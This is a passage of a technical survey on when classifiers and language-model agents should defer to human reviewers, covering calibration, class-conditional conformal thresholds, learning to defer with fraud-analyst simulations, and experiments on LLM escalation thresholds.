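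Even a model that is calibrated at every score can be wrong about a group of cases. Suppose a calibrated model scores a set of messages at 0.008, and 0.8% of them are threats. Nine in ten are in ordinary language, and 0.1% of those are threats. The rest use a slang that the model reads poorly, and 7.1% of those are threats. The system clears both groups, at an expected cost of 7.1 for each slang message. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this *grouping loss*. Recalibration can't remove it, because it gives cases with the same score the same new score. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) warns that the affected cases may not match any category that a person would think to check.

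### Recalibrating the scores

The simplest fix is to collect labelled cases not used in training, measure how often cases with each score are positive, and put those frequencies into the cost formulas. For a system that clears or flags, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no other rule based only on the model's scores has a lower expected cost. If the frequency rises steadily with the score, the operator can move the threshold instead of changing the scores. For example, if 1% of the messages scored at 0.004 are threats, the lower threshold should be 0.004.

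*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that recalibrating the whole range also makes it possible to work out where to move the threshold if the costs or the class balance change. A score calibrated only at the current threshold is enough for today's decision, but it can't be used to find the new threshold.

Two common calibration methods are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on the cutoff calibration error of isotonic regression. They also construct a case in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated however much data is available, because its curve has the wrong shape.

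The optimality proof assumes the true frequencies are known, but they are hard to measure when positive cases are rare. If 3 of 300 messages scored near 0.01 are threats, the observed rate matches the model's estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At the top of that range, the expected cost of clearing a message is nearly three times the cost of reviewing it.

### A separate conformal threshold for each class

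*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of plausible labels and does not require the model's probabilities to be right. We score each labelled case by how badly its true label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave that label. With *n* labelled cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The system acts on the label if the set contains only one, and defers if it contains both or neither.

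The set includes the true label with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the new case is *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the cases was equally likely. (The conformal literature calls this probability "coverage", which is not the coverage defined earlier.) The probability is an average over all cases, so if ten messages in 1,000 are threats, the sets could leave out the true label for all ten and still include it for 99% of messages.

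*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) measured this problem in data on drug candidates, where prediction sets were meant to include the true label 90% of the time. For rare-class compounds, the rate was 0.6 percentage points below that target on a dataset with nearly balanced classes, and 25.2 and 51.1 points below it on two less balanced datasets.

Class-conditional, or *Mondrian*, conformal prediction solves this problem by calculating a separate cut-off from the labelled cases of each class. To limit misses to 5% with 99 labelled threats, the operator sorts the threats by predicted probability and uses the fifth lowest as the lower threshold. A new threat is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in this order, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. The operator sets the upper threshold in the same way from the harmless cases. In the drug data,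 using separate cut-offs brought the shortfall to within a percentage point of zero on all three datasets. On the least balanced dataset, the average number of labels per set rose from 1.12 to 1.49, so a system that deferred ambiguous cases would have deferred many more.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of identity photographs, explains that if there are too few positive cases, the cut-off becomes infinite and the label enters every set. The messaging platform's system then cannot clear anything. This happens with fewer than 19 labelled threats for a 5% limit, and fewer than 99 for a 1% limit. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that with limited samples, the cut-offs can be very noisy and the sets too large.

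The guarantee also holds only on average over the labelled samples the operator might have drawn. With 99 labelled threats and a 1% limit, the lower threshold is the lowest score among them. Over many such samples, the false-negative rate averages 1%, but it exceeds 1% in about 37% of them. The operator can't tell from the sample whether it is one of those.

### Savings and failures in a benchmark of 15 datasets

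In July 2026, Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction as a deferral rule on 15 public datasets, where the share of positive cases ranged from 0.17% (card fraud) to 30% (bad loans). They ran seven kinds of model on each dataset with three calibration settings and ten random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs, and permitted an error rate of 10%. They set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of a miss at 10, and varied the cost of a review.

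The sets included the true label for only 30.5% of positive cases with one cut-off for both classes, compared with 92.2% with separate cut-offs. In the most extreme example, a dataset of failures in truck air-pressure systems, the figure rose from 0.8% to 89.8% for gradient-boosted models. Separate cut-offs also sent many more cases to review, raising the share deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%. A "cost-controlled" version deferred 71.9%.

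The evidence that deferral saved money is weaker. At a review cost of 0.5, the paper reports an average cost per case of 0.313 for the cost-controlled version, 38.6% less than the 0.510 for a single threshold tuned to the error costs. But its summary table gives 0.021 for the cost-controlled version and 0.340 for the tuned threshold. The 0.021 appears to leave out the cost of the reviews. Adding 0.5 for each deferred case raises it to about 0.38, more than the tuned threshold's 0.340.

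The reported break-even prices are also hard to accept. They rise from 0.82 to 4.35 per review as the cost of a miss increases from 5 to 50, but a review is worth at most *ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the costs of the two errors. This limit stays below 1 because a false alarm costs only 1.

The reported savings over the tuned threshold ranged from 13.6% for credit defaults to 65.3% for truck failures. In a sensitivity analysis with a simulated reviewer, savings persisted only while the reviewer's error rate was below 18%, and Singh and colleagues warn that fatigue could increase reviewers' error rates in practice. They write that recalibrating with isotonic regression reduced deferrals, but their results by model family show that it raised them from 26.2% to 41.3% for random forests and nearly doubled the cost for logistic regression.

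### Testing thresholds with a stated confidence

An operator might set the lower threshold as high as possible while missing no more than 5% of the labelled threats. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this kind of rule on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below the 5% limit, because an observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

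Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. Applied to missed threats, the method has four steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled cases.
2. For each candidate, count the misses *k* among the *n* labelled threats.
3. Calculate the probability of *k* or fewer misses if the true false-negative rate were exactly at the limit α. This is the lower tail of a binomial distribution, the sum of C(*n*, *i*) α^*i* (1 − α)^(*n* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *k*.
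4. Accept the candidates for which this probability is small enough, and choose among them.

Testing more thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by testing each candidate at δ, the permitted chance of a mistake, divided by the number of candidates. *Fixed-sequence testing* instead tests the candidates in order, each at the full δ, starting with the one most likely to be safe (here the lowest) and stopping at the first failure.

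Suppose the platform has 500 labelled threats and wants 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of threats. The simple rule allows up to 25 misses in the sample, fixed-sequence testing allows up to 16, and the Bonferroni correction with 100 candidates allows only 10. The guarantee is that, in at least 95% of the samples the platform might have drawn, the chosen threshold has a true false-negative rate of 5% or less.

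For this limit, Tong and colleagues reach the same threshold by ranking the labelled threats. *Learn then Test* is more general because it also works for error rates that do not rise steadily with the threshold, such as selective risk, and for several limits at once. For example, the operator can accept a pair of thresholds only if it passes one test for misses and another for false alarms.

### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

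If the false-negative rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no misses among *n* threats is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The platform therefore needs at least 299 labelled threats, with no misses among them, to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%. Tong and colleagues give the general formula, log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up; here α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If 1% of messages are threats, finding 299 in a random sample requires labelling about 29,900 messages. The table shows how the number of positive cases needed varies with the limit and the kind of guarantee.

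| Limit on the false-negative rate | Conformal guarantee (average) | 95% confidence, no misses seen | 95% confidence, one miss seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |

The 299 threats must be a representative sample of all threats, including those the system would clear. If a platform took them from its own review queue, it would learn nothing about the threats it misses, because every threat in the queue has scored above the lower threshold.

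For some dangers, that many positive cases do not exist. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a killing, and the method reserves half of those 60 for setting the threshold. With 30 cases, the lowest limit on the miss rate anyone could certify, even at 90% confidence, is about 7.4%. They suggested a limit of 20% for users who wanted to keep the false-alarm rate below 40%.

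Checking a limit on the false omission rate takes far fewer labels. If the operator reads 299 randomly chosen cleared messages and finds no threats, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of cleared messages are threats. Every cleared message counts towards the 299, so the operator doesn't need to search for threats. But if 1% of all messages are threats, a program that clears everything has a false omission rate of 1% and just meets the limit. The system in the earlier batch had a rate of 0.63%, well within the limit, even though it cleared six of ten threats.

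The share of threats that the system clears equals the false omission rate times the share of messages cleared, divided by the prevalence of threats. If the system clears 94.6% of messages and 1% of all messages are threats, then keeping the share of threats cleared to 1% or less requires that at most one cleared message in 9,460 be a threat. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator would have to read about 28,300 cleared messages without finding a threat, which would eliminate almost the whole saving.

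### Limiting both kinds of error

The methods above choose thresholds for an existing model. In *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) instead build limits on error rates into training. The operator sets a maximum error rate for each of the two classes, and the algorithm looks for the rule that abstains least while respecting both limits. It learns one region of cases that may be harmless and another of cases that may be positive, and the system abstains where the two overlap.

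The basic guarantee from Kalan and colleagues keeps each true error rate below its limit plus a margin. This margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labelled cases in that class, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. To show why a stricter guarantee can be a problem, they constructed an example in which any rule that keeps both rates strictly below their limits must abstain on every case, while a rule that may just reach the limits never has to abstain. A partly random version of their method needs no margin, but it meets the limits only on average over its random choices.

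With error limits of 5%, their best version abstained on 43.3% of simulated telescope events, compared with 59.7% for an earlier method. Its average error rates were 4.2% and 4.9%. On a dataset of 310 patients with and without spinal disorders, it abstained on 25.9%, compared with 35.0%, but the error rate for one class averaged 5.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. When the average is this close to the limit, individual runs can easily exceed it, as in the simulation by Tong and colleagues.

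None of these limits covers the reviewer's mistakes. If the system clears 1% of all threats and defers 50%, and the reviewer misses 10% of the deferred threats, the whole process misses 6% of all threats.

### When future cases differ from past ones

Every guarantee in this section assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Class-conditional methods need this only within each class, so their guarantees can still hold when prevalence changes. Suppose threats become three times as common, with 30 in a batch of 1,000, but look the same as before. The system still clears 60% of them, but the false omission rate rises from 0.63% to about 1.9%, and the model's probabilities are too low. By Bayes' rule, the odds that each message is a threat are about three times what they were. A score of 0.12 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.29, and the lower threshold should move from 0.01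 to about 0.0033 on the model's old scale.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that ordinary conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when the class mix changes. They restore the guarantee by reweighting the labelled cases to match the new mix, which they can estimate from old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones. They tested this on wine-quality data in which one class fell from 50% to 10% of cases and another rose from 10% to 40%. Reweighting with estimated proportions came close to the target, while the uncorrected method missed it by much more. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated weights.

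Reweighting works if, say, a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. It fails if the positive cases themselves change, as when people adopt new slang or learn which wordings the system clears. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlabelled data cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose a new phrase starts to appear in messages. It could be a joke or a threat, and the platform's old labels and new unlabelled messages would be the same either way. More unlabelled messages would show how common the phrase is, but not what it means. A rule that is safe in both situations therefore has to send the phrase to review, even though review is unnecessary if it is a joke.

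To fill this gap, the operator needs either assumptions about how the population has changed or new labels. Han and colleagues propose labelling a sample of new cases and using a binomial tail to set a threshold for each class. For a 1% limit on both classes at once, with 95% confidence, their method needs at least 437 cases of each class. With fewer positive cases, the threshold becomes infinite, so the limit still holds but the system clears nothing.

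At 1% prevalence, a platform that labels 100 random messages a day finds about one threat a day. Even if it finds no misses, it needs about ten months to re-establish a 1% limit on the miss rate and two months for a 5% limit, and the language of threats may have changed again by then. Large failures show up much sooner. If the system has started to clear 30% of threats, the first ten sampled threats have a 97% chance of including at least one miss.

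In the meantime, the operator can reduce the lower threshold or send unfamiliar messages to review, but both lengthen the review queue. When reviewers cannot keep up, Singh and colleagues suggest raising the permitted error rate until they can handle the deferred cases. The guarantee then holds only at that higher rate, so the size of the review team determines how many threats the system may miss.

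## Benchmark experiments on rules that learn when the reviewer does better

The earlier formulas for a fallible reviewer used the same sensitivity and specificity for every message. But a moderator may recognize threats very well in ordinary English and badly in unfamiliar slang. Learning to defer uses past cases to estimate where a particular reviewer is more likely to be right than the model. A system trained this way keeps some cases where its confidence is low, as in the earlier melanoma example, and passes on some where its confidence is fairly high but the reviewer would do even better.

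### The objective and its substitutes

Let *x* be a case, *y* its true class, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the reviewer's answer. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides alone. If all errors count equally, the aim is to minimise

*L*(*h*, *d*) = E[(1 − *d*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *d*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*}]

where 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The best *h* picks the most probable class. The best *d* defers when the reviewer's probability of being right on that case, P(*m* = *y* | *x*), is at least as high as the probability of that class. With unequal costs, each error counts at its own cost and each deferral adds the price of a review.

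This objective is hard to minimise directly. Training usually adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that follow the slope of the loss, but a small step rarely changes any decision, so the number of errors stays flat and then jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed the surrogate on which much later work builds. The model has one output for each class and one for deferral, which it converts into positive shares *q* that sum to 1. The loss on a training case is

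−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer)

The loss falls as the share of the true class grows and, if the reviewer was right, as the deferral share grows. Over many cases, the loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the probability of each class and to the reviewer's probability of being right. For the message with a 0.12 probability of being a threat, and a reviewer who is right about such messages 95% of the time, the shares are proportional to 0.12, 0.88 and 0.95. Deferral gets the largest share (0.49), so the system defers. If the reviewer were right only 80% of the time, "harmless" would get the largest share and the system would decide alone.

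A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimizing it also minimizes the true objective. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent and showed that the original loss from Madras and colleagues is not. However, the guarantee assumes a model that can represent any function. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, showed that with linear models, the earlier consistent losses can fail to find a classifier and deferral rule that make no errors, even when such a pair exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) offers losses for several reviewers that guarantee both consistency and finding an error-free pair when one exists. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes losses of this kind as the most general result so far.

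A plausible surrogate loss can still lead a system to pick the wrong reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both a reviewer and whether to buy her extra information. In its example, one reviewer has an expected cost of 0.10 unaided and 0.90 with the information, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way, so the system should use the first reviewer unaided. A natural-looking surrogate multiplies the losses for the two choices, which amounts to scoring each reviewer by twice the square root of the product of her two costs. The scores are 0.60 and 0.40, and the system picks the second reviewer because her score is lower. The first reviewer's score is higher only because it includes her 0.90 cost with the information, an option the system would never have used.

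### Simulated fraud analysts with limited time

Much of this theory counts a miss and a false alarm equally and assumes that reviewers have unlimited time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, dropped both assumptions in their method, DeCCaF. They used a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones; 1.1% of the synthetic applications are fraudulent. An alert model trained on the first three months screens later applications, and only those it flags go on to the next stage. When set to flag 5% of honest applications, it caught 52.1% of the fraud in months four to eight. The reported costs cover only the flagged applications, so they leave out nearly half the fraud at that setting.

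Nine simulated analysts review the alerts alongside a second classifier. The simulation produces each analyst's answer by flipping the true label with a probability that depends on the application's features and the alert model's score. Each analyst weights a different random selection of features. Alves and colleagues drew the analysts' average error costs from a distribution centred on the classifier's own, with a cap to exclude very poor analysts.

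The training data contain only one analyst's answer per alert, as they would in most fraud departments. A single model learns from these answers to predict whether a given analyst will be right about a given application. To account for unequal costs, training weights each example by the cost of getting it wrong. In the main setting, a miss costs 17.5 times as much as a false alarm. An application with a 10% chance of being fraudulent then gets a weighted probability of about 66%, and the classifier rejects it. Elkan's approach of applying the costs after training would avoid retraining when the costs change.

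Ranking cases by how much a review saves is enough when there is one reviewer, but with several, the system must also decide who gets which case. Suppose analysts A and B each have time for one case. A would be right about case 1 with probability 0.95 and about case 2 with probability 0.90, while B would be right about case 1 with probability 0.90 and about case 2 with probability 0.60. Giving case 1 to A, who is better at it, leaves case 2 to B, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. The reverse assignment gives 1.80. DeCCaF searches for the best assignment of a whole batch, subject to each analyst's limit for that batch.

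Cost-weighted probabilities identify the decision-maker with the lowest expected cost for any single application, but adding them up across a batch does not give the batch's expected cost. If one application has a 50% chance of being fraudulent and another has a 1% chance, the same gain in weighted probability saves about eight times as much on the first, but the solver, as the paper describes it, treats the two gains as equal.

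The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, with a miss costing 1. Each row has its own team of analysts and averages 25 runs. The classifier and the nine analysts each took about a tenth of the alerts, except in the column for the classifier alone.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Earlier learned method | DeCCaF |
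|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.00 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.20 | 11.13 | 10.20 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.50 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.00 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4%, close to DeCCaF's average advantage over the earlier learned method in the table. Compared with random assignment, the reduction ranges from 1% to 19%. It is smallest in the top row, where misses have the highest cost relative to false alarms and DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of runs, too few to distinguish it from chance.

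These costs also exclude the analysts' time. In the second row, sending about 90 of every 100 alerts to analysts saves 1.18 compared with using the classifier alone. Deferral therefore lowers the total cost only if each review costs less than about 0.013 of a miss, or a little under a quarter of a false alarm.

### Plain rejection as a rival

DeCCaF's tests omit an obvious baseline, a system that defers according to the model's score alone and ignores differences between reviewers. An earlier benchmark from the same group at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, includes it. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 analysts and tested deferral in 300 scenarios. Its baseline rejects the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sends the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they run out of time, and accepts the rest. Two other versions use a learned model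 of each analyst's errors to decide who gets which case.

With the full mix of analysts, the plain rule had the lowest error cost in every setting reported. It reduced the cost from 918 for the classifier alone to between 746 and 768, while the learned versions reduced it to between 765 and 790. With teams of simpler analysts, such as those who mostly followed the model's score, the better of the learned versions beat the plain rule, but by less than 5%.

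The learned versions probably caught less fraud because the training data contained few frauds, and so few examples of an analyst catching or missing one. They mostly reduced false alarms, which were plentiful in the data. The same problem could affect any task with rare, costly positives. DeCCaF may have overcome it, but its tests didn't include a plain rule, so we can't tell.

### Learning two thresholds during use

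Another approach leaves the reviewer's skill aside and learns where the review zone should be. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, consider a small model on a device that can send difficult cases to a larger model on a server. The second decision-maker is therefore a machine, not a person, and the study treats its answers as the truth. If the small model is calibrated, the best thresholds are the ones derived earlier for a perfect reviewer. If it isn't, their algorithm, H2T2, learns the thresholds as cases arrive:

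1. Round the model's scores to 16 levels and list all 136 possible pairs of thresholds, each with a weight of 1.
2. For each new case, pick a pair at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Send the case to the larger model if its score falls between the two thresholds. Otherwise clear or flag it, but still send it with a small probability ε to check the decision.
4. Estimate what each pair would have cost on this case, and reduce the weights of the expensive pairs.

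The random checks are necessary because the system learns whether a case was positive only when it sends the case on. An error found by a random check is counted at 1/ε times its cost, to make up for errors in cases that nobody checked. This makes the estimated cost of every pair correct on average.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the difference between the algorithm's expected total cost and that of the best fixed pair chosen with hindsight. With suitable settings, regret over *T* cases grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on average regret takes eight times as many cases. The bound is loose for realistic numbers of cases. With 10,000 cases, a cost of 1 for a miss and a cost of 0.3 for escalating a case, it is about 0.13 per case, over 40% of the cost of escalating every case. The experiments used a much higher learning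 rate than the one that minimises the bound, and at that rate the bound exceeds the cost of missing every case.

Moothedath and colleagues tested H2T2 on medical images, phishing websites and pictures of cats and dogs, with a cost of 1 for a miss and 0.7 for a false alarm. Its cost was up to 55% lower than that of an existing algorithm that learns a single confidence threshold. The largest saving occurred when the cost of sending a case to the larger model was 0.6. With these error costs, the larger model's answer is worth at most 0.41, so the saving must come from sending fewer cases and from taking the error costs into account when clearing and flagging, which the single-threshold algorithm doesn't do, rather than from choosing better cases to send. On the phishing data, H2T2 barely improved on the single-threshold algorithm, and never sending any cases had a lower cost once the cost of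 sending one passed 0.3.

In a harder test, the small model, trained to find cancer in chest scans, received images of breast tissue instead. Its misses made up 38% of all cases. H2T2 reduced them to below 1%, while false alarms rose from 17% to 28%. This shows that the thresholds can adapt to a model that has become unreliable, although flagging every image would also have eliminated the misses.

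None of these tests resembles the search for rare threats. The error costs were nearly equal, and several of the datasets had at least as many positive cases as harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages are threats and the system clears 60 of them, checking a random 14% of its decisions would reveal about eight of the misses. Each check would also take a human reviewer's time, and if she mistook a threat for a joke, the system would learn to clear similar messages.

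### Learning about a reviewer from few positive cases

Rare positives make it hard to learn when to defer. Mao (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, studies *expert imbalance*, in which deferral algorithms come to favour the majority expert. Suppose the model is as good as the reviewer on harmless messages and worse only on threats. Because threats are rare, always trusting the model gives nearly the best accuracy, but the reviewer never sees the threats the platform hired them to catch. Mao proposes a loss function designed for this imbalance. It improved on existing methods in image classification and in choosing between language models, though neither test involved human reviewers.

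Reviewers' answers are also expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) trains a deferral rule while asking at most one expert about each training case. The algorithm keeps candidate rules that fit the answers so far and asks experts more often about cases where those rules disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. Its theoretical limit on the number of queries assumes that at least one expert is right about each case, which would rule out a threat that everyone misses. The reported match in accuracy also doesn't establish that the miss rate was the same.

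The thresholds are very uncertain when a reviewer has judged only a small sample of known threats. Suppose she caught 45 of 50. Her sensitivity is probably between 78% and 97%, so with the earlier costs and a specificity of 95%, the upper threshold of the review zone could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.47. Learning to defer requires even more known threats, because her sensitivity must be estimated separately for each kind of threat.

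One response is to predict the missing answers, as *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) does from a small set of a new expert's decisions. If that set contains 20 threats and the expert misses one in ten, there is a 12% chance that she missed none of them. Her weaknesses would then have to be inferred from other experts.

### How far simulated reviewers can stand in for people

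Experiments often simulate reviewers because a fair comparison needs every reviewer's answer on every test case. When Alves and colleagues released FiFAR in 2023, they knew of only two public datasets of real answers suitable for training deferral to several people. One had 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other had 1,471 tweets, with about 87 labels per worker. Some early experiments used a simulated expert who was always right about certain kinds of picture and guessed at the rest, a pattern that a deferral rule can learn easily. FiFAR's simulated fraud analysts are more varied, but their errors still follow a formula that stays fixed from training to testing.

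A benchmark's design also determines how much a learned rule can gain. Because DeCCaF's analysts are on average about as good as the classifier, choosing the right one for each case matters a great deal. If every analyst were far better than the classifier, random assignment would do nearly as well. The cost ratios are also design choices. The main ratio in the DeCCaF experiments comes from the alert model's threshold, and the paper acknowledges that a different classifier would have produced a different ratio for the same task. Such experiments can show that one algorithm beats another under stated conditions, or that a method fails even under favorable ones, but they can't show how many frauds a bank would stop.

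Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, tested what happens when reviewers' accuracy changes over time. They simulated reviewers based on three people whose accuracy had shifted while they labelled small photographs. A system that took account of these shifts was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person.

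This is better evidence than simulation alone, but most of the gain came from knowing in advance when each person's accuracy would change. Withholding all feedback on the reviewers' recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. In a similar experiment on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of what a real radiology department would see.

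The standard method has so far done less well on real medical readings. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) is, by its own account, the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images annotated by human experts. A standard version, which trains the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards, did worse than the paper's own variant, which can also give the reviewer guidance from the AI. The gap was particularly clear on the moderate-sized dataset of real readings. The main result is again accuracy, here per label, rather than the share of rare findings caught.

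## Experiments on language models that decide for themselves when to escalate

In the experiments so far, a separate rule chose which cases to pass on. A language model working as an agent often makes this choice itself, as when it approves a loan application without asking anyone first. Its instructions may mention what errors and reviews cost, but no part of the program calculates a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well eight language models make this choice.

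They used four sets of recorded human decisions and asked the models to predict each outcome: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each trial had two turns:

1. The model reads the case, usually with a statement of how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It predicts the outcome and gives a one-sentence reason.
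2. The model sees its own prediction and either acts on it or escalates to a person.

The statement comes from a decision tree, a simple classifier trained on the same data. It lets the researchers vary how accurate the model should expect to be and see how the escalation rate changes. The usual cost rule is that the model should act when its probability of being right is at least 1 − (labour cost / error cost). If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%.

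### Default thresholds from 53% to above 100%

In the baseline runs, the prompt gave no costs. All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and used it to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half its cases. The last column of the table converts this implicit threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it.

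| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no ratio |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no ratio |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. The line is only a rough summary, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily.

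Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer, but their thresholds differ by 38 percentage points. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the prompt gave no costs, but an operator who replaces one model with another may change the escalation policy without realising it.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the statement about accuracy. If a model then escalated 30% of loans, the same share as when the stated accuracy was 85%, they put its self-estimate at 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

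On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loans to 27 points too high on one group of comments. Overconfidence didn't always lead to too few escalations. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had the highest self-estimate and one of the two highest thresholds. The measure is indirect because it assumes that removing the statement affects escalation only by changing the model's expected accuracy, but a model might also escalate more because it has less information.

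### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice for a threshold of 75%.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
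| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone improved its accuracy but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because its reasoning can be reduced but not switched off. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the others.

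These percentages count every wrong choice equally, although some matter much more than others. Acting at 74% accuracy has an average cost of 1.04 escalations, barely more than escalating, while acting at 50% accuracy has an average cost of 2. A score of 87.1% therefore doesn't measure how much avoidable cost remained.

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, worked much better. Qwen3.5-9B was trained to read the accuracy from the prompt, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeded 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 4, the error rate is 20% and the result is 0.8, so the model should act. After training on hotels, loans and comments with six cost ratios from 2 to 50, the model chose correctly in essentially 100% of cases, including cases about films, which were not in the training data.

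When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates the model's ability, because a made-up figure in that range leads it to act at a ratio of 2 and escalate at 8 or above, which is right for any case with a true accuracy between 50% and 87.5%. At a ratio of 4, the right choice depends on whether the true accuracy is above or below 75%, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

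Fine-tuning taught Qwen3.5-9B to apply a threshold, but not to estimate how likely it is to be right on each case, which nobody tells a model in ordinary use. An operator who had a reliable accuracy figure for each case could apply the threshold with one line of code. Getting that figure is the difficult part, and it requires labelled cases.

A language model may base its decision to escalate partly on its own output probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied when GPT-4o declined to answer multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence, calculated from these probabilities and then calibrated, predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as measures such as question difficulty.

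### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

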